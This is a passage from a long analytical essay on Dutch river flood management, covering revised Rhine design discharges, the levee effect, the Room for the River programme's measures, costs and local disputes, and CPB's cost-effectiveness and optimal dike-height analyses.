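Extrapolating to rarer floods enlarges any change in the estimated flow, as a simplified calculation shows. It assumes that the flow rises in a straight line with ln(1/p), where p is the yearly probability of exceeding that flow. The value of ln(1/p) is 4.6 for a 1-in-100 flood and 7.1 for a 1-in-1,250 flood. If new peaks steepen the line without moving its starting point, and raise the 1-in-100 flow by 650 cubic metres per second, they raise the 1-in-1,250 flow by about 1,000. The engineers' calculation was more elaborate, but it also depended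 on a few extreme years.

Hartman's *Veranderingen in de maatgevende hoogwaterstanden voor de Rijn en zijn takken* (1995), a working paper from Rijkswaterstaat's institute for inland waters, already covered the changes in design water levels that followed from the recent high waters. In 2001 the government formally raised the design discharge of the Rhine from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres per second and that of the Meuse from 3,650 to 3,800. According to Delft Hydraulics' *Onderzoek naar effectiviteit van noodoverloopgebieden* (2001), a Rhine flow of 16,000 would bring water levels above the existing design levels by about 30 centimetres on the Waal and the IJssel and 20 centimetres on the Neder-Rijn and Lek.

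The water authorities had barely finished strengthening these dikes. Schielen says that under the existing method they would have had to raise all of them again after 1995, and that this could not go on indefinitely.

The government caused part of this shortfall itself. In 1993 it had cut the figure from Becht's 16,500 of 1977 to 15,000, which lowered the design level on the Waal by 45 centimetres. The revision to 16,000 restored about 30 of those centimetres. If the government had kept Becht's figure for the works of the 1990s, the two peaks would not have required another round of raising.

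Later methods also make the revised figure look too high for its purpose. Extending a curve ignores physical limits, such as the flooding that would occur upstream in Germany before an extreme flow reached Lobith. KNMI, the Dutch weather institute, reports a calculated probability below 1 in 30,000 per year for 16,000 cubic metres per second in the present climate, where the old rule gave 1 in 1,250. The rule that made another round of raising seem unavoidable probably overstated the chance of that flow more than twentyfold. However, many dikes were weaker than their height suggested, and climate change may yet make the flow as likely as the rule assumed. Flows like those of 1993 and 1995 have an annual probability of about 1 in 100 today and become about three times as likely by 2050 in all of KNMI's scenarios.

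### The levee effect

Dutch specialists also had a more general argument against ever-higher dikes, based on the levee effect. According to the edie article, investment in houses, industry and roads increases behind a stronger dike until the larger potential damage cancels out the lower probability of flooding.

The argument goes back to the American geographer Gilbert White, who wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that floods may be acts of God but flood losses are largely the work of people, who choose to build in the floodplain. White criticised a national policy that relied on levees and dams, and discussed other adjustments alongside them, such as land-use rules, changes to buildings, emergency measures and insurance.

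A levee stops the small, frequent floods that used to remind people which land floods. Land that was too wet to build on becomes valuable, and over the decades it fills with buildings and with newcomers who have no experience of flooding there. When a flood exceeds the levee, it does far more damage than the same flood would have done before the levee was built, and the people who lost most ask for a higher levee.

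Giuliano Di Baldassarre and colleagues turned these steps into equations in *Socio-hydrology: conceptualising human-flood interactions* (2013). Their model follows a settlement's size, its distance from the river, the height of its dikes and its memory of past floods. Memory jumps after a flood and then decays as e^(−μt) until the next one, where μ is the rate at which people forget. People stay away from the river while memory is strong and move closer as it fades. A community that also raises its dikes after each flood has fewer floods to remember, so it builds more in the meantime and suffers rarer but worse disasters. The model shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how strong the effect is, because the modellers assumed both the forgetting and the attraction to the river.

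*Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding et al., 2023) measures the effect in American floodplains by using historical settlement data to compare building before and after levees were constructed. Urban expansion accelerated by about 60% in the protected floodplains and about 30% in the surrounding counties, so roughly half of the acceleration was growth shared by the whole area. The expansion slowed from the late 1970s, after the federal government introduced flood insurance tied to land-use rules, which suggests that policy can weaken the levee effect.

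*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality along the Jamuna River, Bangladesh* (Ferdous et al., 2020) compares areas with different levels of protection. An embankment built in the 1960s runs along the river's right bank, while the left bank has none. Population density had grown more where protection was stronger, and in the 2017 flood the death rate was lower in the less protected areas, perhaps because people used to flooding are better prepared for it. But engineers build embankments to protect towns that are already important and likely to grow, so the embankment may not have caused the population growth, and the deaths from a single flood are a small sample.

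*Nighttime light data reveal how flood protection shapes human proximity to rivers* (2018), by Mård, Di Baldassarre and Mazzoleni, shows a weaker version of the effect. It uses satellite images of lights at night to track how close people live to rivers. After damaging floods, societies with little protection tended to resettle further away, while those with strong protection showed no significant change. This suggests that protection mainly removes a reason to leave, rather than drawing people towards the river.

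This does not show that dikes are self-defeating. In Breusers and Vis's figures for the Dutch rivers, moving from a standard of 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,250 cuts expected damage from 7,600 to 1,400 million guilders. To cancel that gain, the stricter standard would have to make the property behind the dikes more than five times as valuable as it would otherwise have become. Built-up land behind Dutch dikes grew sixfold during the twentieth century, but the whole country also became far richer and more populous, so not all of that growth can be attributed to the dikes. The levee effect probably cancels part of the gain in safety, but its more serious consequence is that it makes each flood more damaging.

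The levee effect is also a doubtful reason for lower dikes once people have moved in. In van Dantzig's formula, more property behind a dike justifies a stricter standard. The Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat wrote in 1993 that people had first lived on the higher ground along the rivers, then spread to the lower parts as protection improved, and had become less aware of the danger. The research team counted this growth among the reasons why safety now mattered more. If the levee effect had driven the policy of 1996, the government would probably have limited building behind the dikes. It restricted building on the river side instead.

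### Which explanation fits the sequence

The high waters help explain when policy changed, because they brought the rivers to the top of the political agenda and released money and legal powers that two commissions had failed to obtain. They do little to explain why policy moved away from raising dikes. The floods of 1926 and 1953 had both led to higher defences, and the first response in 1995 was again to raise them, even on the Meuse, where a commission had just recommended a different approach.

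Landscape politics explains why another round of dike raising was so unattractive. By the late 1990s, according to edie, the public was very reluctant to accept higher dikes, even though designers now went out of their way to avoid demolition. Protest alone had already led the government to adopt narrower, better-designed dikes in 1993, and buildings were mostly safe after that. Without a new need for higher dikes, the Netherlands might well have completed that programme and stopped there.

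The statistical rule created the new demand and changed the kind of problem engineers had to solve. The second effect may be the most important link in the sequence. In 1993 the research team had rejected floodplain excavation as a substitute because weak dikes would still need strengthening however low the water stood. By the end of the decade the water authorities had strengthened them, and the Delta Programme's *What about the 18000 m3 river discharge* describes a Rhine that could then safely carry 15,000 cubic metres per second. The remaining difference in water level was 20 to 30 centimetres, which river widening can deal with. If this reading is right, the emergency dike works helped to make river widening practical. This is an inference from the order of events, not from an official document of the time.

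Plan Ooievaar and its successors provided a worked-out alternative at that moment, with supporters outside the engineering world. The idea had existed since 1986 and had not displaced dikes in 1993, so it may have been necessary for the shift away from them but was not sufficient. Its purpose also changed after the high waters. According to Resource, priorities then moved from developing nature to safety, and the digging that had begun as a way to bring back marshes became a way to lower flood levels.

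Climate change became a more important argument during the 1990s. The 1993 research team left it out of the design discharge. By 1999 Jansen expected the Rhine to carry more water in January and February, because precipitation that used to lie as snow in Switzerland until April would fall as rain. In the Los Angeles Times' *Netherlands Enlists Nature to Sway the Seas* (2003), officials gave climate change as the main reason for the new policy. Bert Keijts, who headed the government's water department, added that the ground eventually becomes too weak to carry a higher dike. Because these statements came later, they are better evidence of why officials continued with widening than of why they began.

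The remaining explanation, that the hazard came to be accepted as permanent, does not seem enough to account for the change. Its best support is Schielen's remark, also made by Jansen in 1999, that raising the dikes could not go on indefinitely, since that objection only makes sense if high water is expected to keep coming. But van Dantzig had already summed losses over an endless future in 1956, and in his simplest model a permanent hazard of constant size requires raising the dikes once, by enough, and then repairing them forever. The 1993 research team also discussed long-term upkeep and silting, and it still recommended dikes.

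The design standard for the Rhine kept changing. Between 1956 and 2001 the design discharge went from 18,000 m³/s to 16,500, then to 15,000 and back up to 16,000. A recalculation in 1984 also raised the expected water levels for the same flow by as much as 0.9 metres. Officials gave assurances each time that the figures were sound, and villages such as Brakel were harmed by the changes more than once. By the 1990s people along the rivers had good reason to think that the next dike heightening would not be the last, and climate change gave them another. The expectation of repeated heightening, with serious local harm each time, fits the timing of the turn away from raising dikes much better than a new belief that floods would never end.

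## Room for the River, 1996 to 2019: what was built and what was refused

The 1996 policy line stopped builders from taking more space out of the floodplains, but it did not lower the water. After the government raised the design discharge of the Rhine to 16,000 cubic metres per second in 2001, it had to either raise the dikes again or lower the river's water level. It mostly chose to lower the water level, in a programme called Room for the River (*Ruimte voor de Rivier*).

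### How river widening lowers a flood

A river's flow equals its cross-section multiplied by the speed of the water, which is why a larger cross-section lowers the level. For a wide river with an even bed, they can estimate the effect with Manning's formula, named after a nineteenth-century Irish engineer:

Q = (1/n)·B·h^(5/3)·S^(1/2)

Here Q is the flow, B the width, h the depth, S the slope and n the roughness of the bed. Solving for the depth gives

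h = (n·Q/(B·S^(1/2)))^(3/5).

If a river is 9 metres deep in flood and drops 10 centimetres per kilometre, a rise in flow from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres per second, or 6.7%, raises its depth by 3.9%, or 35 centimetres. The inputs are round numbers for illustration, and the programme's engineers used far more detailed models, but the result is close to the 30 centimetres that Delft Hydraulics had calculated for the Waal. To bring the water back to its old level, engineers would have to make the river 6.7% wider along its whole length. Roughness matters about as much as width. If trees and scrub make the bed 10% rougher, the water rises by about 53 centimetres.

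Most of the benefit lies upstream of the works. Below a widened stretch the river is as narrow as before, so the water level at the lower end of the stretch doesn't change. Within the stretch, the wider channel carries the same flow with less slope, so the surface rises less steeply going upstream. The reduction in level is therefore largest at the upper end of the stretch. Farther upstream, it halves about every 19 kilometres in this example.

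Short projects achieve little on an ordinary stretch of river, for the same reason. Widening the whole example river by 10% would lower the water level by 50 centimetres, but widening only 3 kilometres of it would lower the level by about 5 centimetres. Widening a bottleneck is more promising, because a narrow passage can raise the water level for a long way upstream.

### From 600 options to 39 measures

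Most of the available measures change one term of the formula. Moving a dike inland adds width, and so does a high-water channel, which is a second route for the river through land behind the dike. The channel carries water only during floods and can be farmed the rest of the time. In a depoldering, engineers lower or remove the dike around a polder so that the river can flow across it.

Engineers can also dig out the floodplains, which centuries of silt have raised. The Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Eindrapportage PKB-fase Ruimte voor de Rivier* (2007) describes stripping off the clay, and sometimes part of the sand beneath it, or cutting a side channel parallel to the river. Engineers can deepen the main channel too. Other measures reduce resistance to the flow. Bridges, roads and ferry ramps in the floodplain raise the water level upstream. Groynes, the short dams that jut out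 from the banks to keep the shipping channel in place, do the same in a flood, so lowering them reduces the water level.

Only retention reduces the flow itself, by storing part of the water beside the river until the peak has passed. The government left retention out of the programme but used all the other measures, including stronger dikes.

Officials began with about 600 possible projects. For each one, they worked out the cost, the effects on housing, work and recreation, and how many centimetres it would lower the water. A computer tool nicknamed the *Blokkendoos* (box of blocks) let people in the region combine projects along a whole branch of the river and see their combined effect, since each project changes the effect of its neighbours. The provinces also wrote a joint recommendation, which the government followed as far as the budget allowed.

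The Dutch cabinet's *Ontwerp Planologische Kernbeslissing Ruimte voor de Rivier* (2005), a draft national spatial plan, called the choice to widen rivers a *trendbreuk*, a break with the past. It allowed dike strengthening only on stretches where other measures were unsuitable or unaffordable. These stretches were mostly along the Neder-Rijn and the Lek, and along tidal rivers further west such as the Oude Maas. The planned works used up all the room for widening along the Lek, so the government gave that branch no further task after 2015.

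The draft plan drew 2,843 responses from the public. Most concerned a high-water channel between Veessen and Wapenveld on the IJssel, and many others the plans to move the dikes at Lienden and at Lent, opposite Nijmegen. The government replaced the relocation at Lienden with floodplain excavation and stronger dikes, but kept the channel and the relocation at Lent. The cabinet adopted the plan, with 39 measures, in December 2005, and both houses of parliament approved it unanimously in 2006.

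### What the programme delivered

The programme's safety target was only to cancel the rise in design water levels that came with the higher design discharges of 2001. Olde Wolbers, Das and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Eindevaluatie Ruimte voor de Rivier*, the final evaluation that Rijkswaterstaat commissioned, that the programme met this target apart from small local deviations. They rely partly on calculations by Deltares, the successor of Delft Hydraulics. Programma Ruimte voor de Rivier's *31ste Voortgangsrapportage*, the last progress report, puts the largest falls in flood level at about 70 centimetres.

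Sources disagree on how much the programme built. Rijkswaterstaat reports 39 measures at 34 locations, while the final evaluation lists 34 of the 39 planned measures. The second count is more convincing because the progress report names the five measures that the programme dropped. Two would have strengthened dikes, and the others would have lowered some groynes, lowered an embankment and removed an obstacle. They were unnecessary because other projects had lowered the water by more than the plan required.

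The budget was €1,987 million in 2002 and €2,219 million when the cabinet adopted the plan, based on an estimate with a margin of 37% either way. At the end of 2017 the budget was €2,301 million and the expected cost €2,265 million. Inflation adjustments accounted for more than 90% of the increase since 2002. The later figures leave out about €146 million for the programme's own organisation, which the ministry moved to another fund in 2011, so the full cost was about €2.4 billion. That is still a good result for a project of this size, helped by favourable tenders that saved €227 million.

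The programme did less well at meeting its deadline. Only 25 of the 34 measures reached their safety target by the end of 2015, and eight more did so in 2016 and 2017. The last, the Reevediep, a new channel near Kampen, would not reach it until about 2022, and officials moved its safety target to a different project. De Groot (2018) nevertheless stated in a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid De Groot*, that the programme had kept to its schedule and budget. Parliament ended its special oversight in January 2019, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Jaarrapportage grote projecten over 2018*, and Rijkswaterstaat gives 2019 as the year of completion.

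### Nijmegen, the Overdiepse Polder and the Noordwaard

At Nijmegen the Waal bends sharply and narrows, which makes it one of the worst bottlenecks on the river. Engineers moved the dike on the northern bank 350 metres inland and dug a second channel, leaving an island between the two channels. Residents of Lent whose properties lay in the way had to leave. *Metamorphosis of a Waterway* (Rădulescu, Leendertse and Arts, 2021) reports that they proposed an alternative, but it could not carry the flow the government required.

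The city also disliked the plan at first, because it had just received approval for a large housing project on the same bank. It changed its mind when it saw what it could gain. It secured a new bridge over the Waal in agreements with the national government, and the works led to a renewed riverfront and a park on the island. The programme also paid the city €48.5 million on a damage claim.

In the Overdiepse Polder, on the lower Meuse, engineers opened farmland to the river at high water, and farmers who stayed rebuilt their farms on mounds. People on the northern coast used the same method before they had dikes. The mounds greatly reduce the harm from flooding, though the fields still flood. The final design lowered the river by 3 centimetres less than the original plan would have.

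The Noordwaard is a polder of almost 2,500 hectares south-east of Dordrecht. Engineers lowered 2 kilometres of its dike to 2 metres above sea level, so river water now flows in every winter. This gives the water an extra route to the sea, which lowers flood levels upstream at Gorinchem by 30 centimetres.

About 75 families lived there. Of the 25 farming families, 15 had to leave because too little farmland would remain, and about half of the other 50 had to move because their homes would no longer be safe. Officials visited residents at home to work out individual solutions. They offered to buy houses at their pre-programme value and helped farmers look for new land. Residents who wanted to stay could get money to move to higher ground or protect their homes, and the design included a new mound with room for ten dwellings.

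Most residents still resented having to suffer for the safety of Dordrecht and its surroundings, and twelve of them took their objections to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. They won some changes, including evacuation routes. The government chose to dig several smaller channels because these also restored old creeks and made the area more attractive for nature and recreation. One large channel would have been cheaper to build and maintain.

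### Why local governments agreed

That choice at the Noordwaard reflects the programme's second objective, which officials called spatial quality. It meant a project should leave an area more useful, more attractive and easier to adapt later. Only the safety target was binding, and how much spatial quality a project could add depended on the money available. But the objective gave a municipality a reason to want a project it would otherwise have fought.

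The programme's structure strengthened this incentive. Rijkswaterstaat carried out about a third of the projects itself and left the rest to water authorities, provinces and municipalities. Those bodies could propose their own designs as long as they achieved the required drop in water level on time and within budget. The central programme carried the risks they could not control, such as delays in buying land. An independent group of designers and other specialists, the Q-team, advised on each project and later judged the result.

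Olde Wolbers and colleagues say the second objective won support for drastic works, which made the safety target easier to reach. Utrecht University's *Ready for the rising water* gives the same explanation for the relatively low resistance its researchers found. This is plausible and fits Nijmegen well, since a city could weigh a lost strip of land against a bridge and a park. It applies less well to the people who had to move, such as farmers in the Noordwaard, who mostly gained a fair price.

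The 1995 evacuation and the earlier quarrels over dikes probably helped too. A programme that offered new parks might have met much more resistance without the recent fear of a flood, or without the threat of higher dikes.

### The emergency storage areas that the government dropped

While officials were planning the widening, the government also considered what to do if a flood exceeded the design discharge. A commission under D. Luteijn studied whether to flood selected areas on purpose in that case. Its report, *Gecontroleerd overstromen* ("controlled flooding"; Luteijn, 2002), recommended this because flooding a few well-prepared areas could prevent much greater damage in places with more people and businesses.

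The commission proposed the Ooijpolder near Nijmegen, the Rijnstrangen, and the eastern part of the Beerse Overlaat on the Meuse. The last two were former spillways, but the people now living in these areas had come to expect the same protection as everyone else.

Storage needs a lot of land. To take 1,000 cubic metres per second off a flood peak for two days, an area must hold about 173 million cubic metres. At an average depth of 4 metres, that is 43 square kilometres, nearly twice the size of the Noordwaard. Officials must also open the area at the right time, because if they open it too early, it is full before the peak arrives, and if they wait too long, a dike may already have broken elsewhere.

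In the Ooijpolder, residents formed a group called the Hoogwaterplatform, challenged the commission's facts and lobbied in The Hague. By 2003 opinions on the need for emergency storage, its cost and its locations conflicted so much that the ministry asked Delft Hydraulics for a second opinion, *Aanvullend deskundigenoordeel noodoverloopgebieden* (Dijkman, Klijn and Ogink, 2003). In January 2005 parliament passed a motion to move part of the money reserved for emergency storage to Room for the River, and the government transferred €200 million. The government later gave up the reserved areas along the Rhine altogether.

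It is hard to say how much of this was due to the residents. The technical case against the proposed areas was also strong, since they were too small to be worth their cost. Larger areas would have been worthwhile, but would have put more people in the path of the water and probably provoked more opposition. Widening the river was also a more attractive use of the money for politicians, because they could present it as protection for everyone along the river, while emergency storage required them to name in advance the people whose homes they would flood.

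The government accepted deliberate flooding in the Noordwaard but refused to create emergency storage areas. In the Noordwaard, officials first changed how the land was used and bought out or compensated the people affected, then let the river in routinely. This makes flooding less likely for everyone who still lives behind a dike. An emergency storage area would have kept its houses and farms and might have stayed dry for centuries, but its residents would have had to accept that during extreme high water the government would flood their area to protect others.

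This makes it harder to believe that accepting the hazard as permanent changed Dutch policy. The 2005 draft plan assumed that climate change would require continued investment, and it reserved land for works after 2015. Yet it still aimed to keep high water away from inhabited land. It treated retention as a last resort, to be used only when the design discharge of the Rhine reached about 18,000 cubic metres per second.

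### What the evaluations praised, and what they missed

The early evaluations were favourable. Andersson Elffers Felix (2013) found the budget sufficient and the schedule nearly on track, and the final evaluation concluded that the programme had met both objectives. The evaluators drew on earlier studies that had involved independent research institutes and consulted residents, water authorities and contractors, according to answers to the Tweede Kamer. Other engineers can check the hydraulic calculations behind the finding on safety, but the finding on spatial quality is harder to check. The Q-team found improvement in every project area, though sometimes only a little where the work consisted of stronger dikes or lower groynes. It had also advised on the designs it was judging.

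A more serious limitation is that the programme kept to its original assignment for more than fifteen years. During that time, engineers learned more about how dikes fail, climate scientists published new scenarios, and new safety standards took effect in January 2017. Programme managers left these developments to other programmes. Their discipline helps explain the good financial result, but it also means the completed programme met a standard that the law had already replaced.

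Widened rivers also need upkeep. Trees and scrub had grown wild in the floodplains, and Rijkswaterstaat had to clear them before the water levels would match the calculations. By the end of 2017 it had removed 68% of the rough vegetation on land it did not own within the main flood path. Officials described this as a one-off effort to catch up, but plants grow back, and the programme's new nature areas will also need cutting if the river is to keep its capacity.

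The rivers also have less room left for widening than before. The Rhine's design discharge might rise this century from 15,000 to 18,000 cubic metres per second, and the government estimated in 2005 that the land between the dikes could carry at most 1,400 of the extra 3,000. Schielen's objection that the Dutch could not keep raising dikes indefinitely therefore applies to widening as well. Eventually engineers run out of floodplain to dig and have to take inhabited land, store water or raise the dikes again.

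The clearest example of a neglected problem is the river bed, which is sinking because the current carries away more sand and gravel than arrives from upstream. Schielen says that groundwater falls with the bed, which dries out floodplains and nature reserves. Ships have trouble near Nijmegen and at some locks, where fixed structures now stick up above the bed. More of the Rhine's water also flows into the Waal and less into the IJssel, so in dry periods less reaches the IJsselmeer, the lake that is the country's main freshwater reserve.

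Officials could have foreseen at least part of the riverbed's sinking. In 2007 the Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat noted that the main channel had scoured, and gave this as a reason why the groynes no longer needed their full height. But the planners' target was to lower flood levels by 2015, and it did not require them to stop the bed from sinking. According to Rijkswaterstaat, the sense of urgency eased after the works were complete, and the sinking bed became one of the reasons for a successor programme, Room for the River 2.0, in April 2025.

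## How the costs of dikes and river widening were compared, 2000 to 2014

When parliament approved Room for the River in 2006, the Dutch government's bureau for economic analysis, CPB, had already described a package with more dike strengthening that would meet the same standard for about a third less money. CPB had studied the costs and benefits of six "room for water" projects in 2000, and the managers of Room for the River later asked it to assess the whole plan. It published the results in two parts in April 2005. In the first, it worked out how safe each dike ring should be, and in the second, it took the legal standard as given and looked for the cheapest way to meet it.

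### What a unit of safety cost

In the second part, *Kosteneffectiviteit van maatregelen en pakketten*, Ebregt, Eijgenraam and Stolwijk (2005) compared 622 possible works along the rivers. To measure safety in the same way for works as different as moving a dike and lowering a groyne, they multiplied the fall in the design water level by the length of river over which it occurs. Lowering the water by 30 centimetres along 10 kilometres counts as 3,000 square metres. Raising the dikes by 30 centimetres along the same stretch counts the same, because both add 30 centimetres to the dikes' height above the water.

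They then compared whole packages, each able to handle a flow of 16,000 cubic metres per second at Lobith. One consisted entirely of dike strengthening. The government's preferred package consisted mostly of works to lower the water, with some dike strengthening where those were not enough. The unit costs below are the packages' costs divided by their square metres. The costs include future upkeep, and the widening columns cover all the works that lower the water, including groynes and dredging.

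| River branch | Dikes only, € million | Dikes, € per m² | Widening in the preferred package, € million | Widening, € per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waal | 771 | 26,200 | 1,004 | 23,500 |
| IJssel | 339 | 10,100 | 660 | 15,800 |
| Neder-Rijn and Lek | 190 | 7,400 | 325 | 25,200 |
| Meuse (lower part) | 72 | 10,000 | 109 | 13,900 |

River widening cost less per unit than dikes only on the Waal. It cost more than one and a half times as much as dikes on the IJssel, and more than three times as much on the Neder-Rijn and Lek. These figures cannot be compared between branches, because the unit, a square metre, represents far more water on the Waal. Even on the Waal, the widening package cost more in total than dikes, because it lowered the water by more than the standard required.

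Individual projects differed widely from these averages. Lowering the groynes on the Waal cost €73 million, while an average project with the same benefits would have cost €190 million. On the Neder-Rijn, planners had added the excavation of the Doorwerthsche Waarden, a floodplain near Arnhem, to achieve the last small reduction in water level they needed. The excavation cost €46 million, about nine times the average for what it achieved. Ebregt and colleagues pointed out that the planners could have sent slightly less water down the Neder-Rijn instead. Relaxing the target there by 5 centimetres would have added only 1.4 centimetres to the reduction needed on the Waal and the IJssel.

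Widening has a safety advantage that this measure misses, because higher dikes allow deeper floods. When a dike breaks, the water behind it can rise as high as the lowest part of the surrounding dikes. Eijgenraam (2005), in *Veiligheid tegen overstromen*, the first part of the CPB study, estimated that dikes 1.5 metres higher around the Betuwe, the land between the Waal and the Neder-Rijn, would increase the material damage of a flood there from €16.4 billion to €22.7 billion. This confirms the objection that Schielen of Rijkswaterstaat makes to ever-higher dikes, but along the upper rivers the deeper flooding cancels only about a tenth of the benefit of raising a dike, far less than the difference in cost on the IJssel or the Neder-Rijn.

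### What the extra money bought

The preferred package cost €2,214 million and the dikes-only package €1,372 million, a difference of €842 million. To see what the extra money bought, Ebregt and colleagues used the costs of all the projects to estimate an average price for each benefit. A hectare of new nature cost €229,000. Projects that improved an area's spatial quality cost €2.5 million more per kilometre of river, and those that made it more attractive for recreation cost €3.2 million more per kilometre.

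At these prices, the additional benefits of the preferred package come to €652 million, which leaves €190 million unexplained. But the prices are average project costs and don't measure what anyone would have paid for the benefits. Nature cost several times as much per hectare as in the government's ordinary nature programmes. This is why CPB concluded that combining safety with nature in one project generally saves no money. A government that wanted both could strengthen the dikes and buy nature elsewhere. Returning polders to the tide along the Scheldt cost even more than the river projects, at an average of €381,000 per hectare.

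CPB's cheaper alternative combined stronger dikes along the IJssel, the Neder-Rijn and the Lek with measures to lower the water on the Waal and the Meuse. It kept the Noordwaard and Overdiepse Polder projects but replaced the dike relocation at Lent with a cheaper project. It would have cost €1,487 million, €727 million less than the government's preferred package. Adding back all the widening along the IJssel would have raised the cost to about €1.8 billion, still €400 million less than the government's package.

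The government chose to pay more because of the landscape, new nature and the expectation of higher flows later. CPB could not fully price any of these. The economists considered asking people what they would pay for spatial quality, but decided against it because a survey covering hundreds of projects would be an enormous job, the concept was too vague, and many economists distrust answers to such questions. They wrote that it was a political decision whether the benefits were worth the money. When the government rejected the mixed package, it in effect valued the benefits it would have lost at €727 million or more.

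The method also favoured dikes in one respect, because it gave projects credit for improving the landscape but rated those that harmed it the same as those that left it unchanged. By 2005 designers could avoid most of the harm that dikes did to houses and landscape, at extra cost, so counting that harm probably wouldn't reverse the result on the Neder-Rijn. It could matter more on the IJssel, where the difference is smaller.

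The argument from higher flows is only partly convincing. Eijgenraam agreed that large works with high start-up costs, such as moving a dike, should be big enough for the more distant future. But the programme's target was the flow engineers had calculated for 2001, with no allowance for climate change after that date. In CPB's June note to parliament, *Urgentie van acties omtrent veiligheid tegen overstromen* (2005), he and his colleagues wrote that targets were this narrow because opponents could legally object to any work that went beyond the standard. In the 1990s the water authorities had therefore built and even moved dikes for exactly 15,000 cubic metres per second, when it could already have been clear that the figure would rise.

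### The choice at Lent

CPB criticised the dike relocation at Lent, which it calls Veur-Lent, more than any other project. The relocation cost €338 million. Digging out two floodplains instead would have cost €150 million, and the city of Nijmegen supported this alternative. It would also have met the standard, though it would have lowered the water by only about half as much (2,946 square metres against 5,666). It was only slightly cheaper per square metre, so most of the saving would have come from buying less capacity.

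Ebregt and colleagues said they lacked the information to compare the two options properly. They thought the dike would have to move eventually, perhaps after many decades, and that the land had to stay free of buildings until then. Once the dike moved, part of the digging would turn out to have been unnecessary.

The choice depends on how long digging would postpone moving the dike. As a rough calculation, suppose the city digs now and moves the dike T years later at the same real cost and, in the worst case, the digging is of no further use after that. At the 4% discount rate that CPB used, the total is 150 + 338·e^(−0.04T) million euros. This is less than the €338 million cost of moving the dike now if T is more than about 15 years. At a 2% rate, T would have to be more than about 29 years. If the digging really lasted for several decades, waiting to move the dike was cheaper at either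 rate.

The calculation largely leaves out the relocation's benefits other than safety. Ebregt and colleagues valued the project's benefits at €155 million, and at CPB's average price for the Waal, the lower water alone accounts for about €147 million of that. They assigned almost no value to the island park and the new riverfront, which later helped to win over the city, and their database had no entry for new building opportunities. To justify moving the dike immediately, these benefits would have had to be worth €188 million, minus whatever the digging would have saved only temporarily. Nobody estimated their value beforehand, so it is still unclear whether the government overpaid.

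### Why the flood probability has to keep falling

Eijgenraam had planned to use van Dantzig's formula for the best dike height in the first part of the study, but he found it incomplete and wrong. The formula covers only one round of work, so it credits the first raising with benefits that belong to later ones and always makes the first raising too large. It also gives no answer if the economy grows faster than the discount rate, because the losses then add up to an infinite sum.

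In his own model, the damage that a flood would do grows each year with the economy, and the water may rise as well, so the expected yearly loss increases. Each time a dike is raised, there are start-up costs, such as planning, moving equipment and breaking up the road on top, so it makes no sense to add a centimetre a year. The best plan is to let the expected loss rise to an upper limit, raise the dike enough to bring the loss down to a lower limit, and repeat.

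Two rules fix the limits. The first is to build as soon as the reduction in expected loss in the first year covers a year's interest on the cost. If s is the expected loss just before the work, S the loss just after it, I the cost and δ the discount rate, this means

s − S = δ·I.

The second rule concerns the size of the work. An extra centimetre costs k today, but it saves k at the next raising, D years later. The centimetre should be added as long as the difference is less than the damage it prevents in the meantime. If α is the fraction by which each centimetre lowers the flood probability, and β the rate at which the expected loss grows, the best size is reached when

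k·(1 − e^(−δD)) = α·S·(1 − e^(−(δ−β)D))/(δ − β).

The following example is a new calculation for the simple case in which building costs stay constant. It uses round numbers close to CPB's values for the upper rivers. A flood would cost €5 billion. The economy grows by 2% a year and rising water adds 1%, so β is 3%. The discount rate is 4% and α is 0.03. Raising the dike costs a fixed €14 million plus €1 million per centimetre.

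With these values, the best plan is to raise the dike by 50 centimetres every 50 years. Each raising costs €64 million, and the interest on that is about €2.6 million a year. Each raising also cuts the expected loss from €3.3 million a year to €0.7 million, a saving just large enough to cover the interest.

| Year | Damage in a flood | Flood probability before raising | After raising |
|---|---|---|---|
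| 0 | €5.0 billion | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 6,800 |
| 50 | €13.6 billion | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 18,600 |
| 100 | €36.9 billion | 1 in 11,300 | 1 in 50,400 |

The expected loss always stays within the same band, but the acceptable flood probability falls by almost two-thirds every 50 years because there is more to lose. A law that fixes the probability once, as Dutch law did at the time, therefore becomes too lax as the country grows richer. In reality, building costs also rise because engineers use the cheapest options first, which slows the fall somewhat. For the Betuwe, CPB put the appropriate probability at 1 in 750 for 2001 and 1 in 1,550 for 2045.

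The model treats the hazard as permanent. The prospect of later works makes the first one smaller and also reduces the cost of mistakes. Eijgenraam calculated the cost of following the best plan for a middle climate scenario if that scenario proved wrong. If the water in the upper rivers did not rise at all, the total cost of works and floods would be 0.9% higher than with perfect foresight. If it rose as much as in the high scenario, the cost would be 1.0% higher. The errors cost so little because the next generation can build earlier or later than planned. This holds only for a plan that starts out close to the best one, and for a danger that leaves people able to correct the plan. Building too little costs more than building too much, so he advised acting slightly earlier than the model indicates.

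### How strict the river standards should have been

Eijgenraam applied the model to 22 dike rings along the rivers. In 16 of them the best average level of safety was higher than the law required, and in nine it was more than twice as high. This suggested that the standards were much too lax, but CPB withdrew that conclusion two months later in its note to parliament. The average covered the period until the dikes were next raised, so it described the safety people would need in 25 or 30 years. A fairer measure was the average acceptable loss divided by the damage a flood would do in a given year. On that basis, nine of 21 rings needed a stricter standard in 2015, five of them one more than twice as strict. In five other rings, the best flood probability was at least twice what the law allowed. CPB now considered the standards reasonable for the river area as a whole.

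The large differences between dike rings remained. They come mainly from how much dike each ring needs per resident. The Gelderse Vallei had 263,000 residents behind 5.5 kilometres of river dike, for which the revised calculation justified a probability of about 1 in 30,000. The Noordwaard had about 300 residents behind 21 kilometres, for which the calculation justified about 1 in 50. Yet the law set a stricter standard for the Noordwaard (1 in 2,000) than for the Gelderse Vallei (1 in 1,250). CPB told parliament that it would have to weigh efficiency against equal treatment.

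Eijgenraam's results also show that the river programme was worth its cost on safety grounds alone. For the part of the area he studied, the reduction in expected damage justified an investment of up to €2.7 or €2.8 billion, and the government planned to spend €2.1 billion there. A cheaper package would have been an even better investment. But the calculation treats each ring separately, although a flood in one lowers the risk in the others. If the Betuwe flooded, its 307,000 residents would suffer, but the other rings along the upper rivers would be safe. The maximum justified investment could therefore be much lower. The study also left out piping and other weaknesses in the dikes, which would probably raise it.

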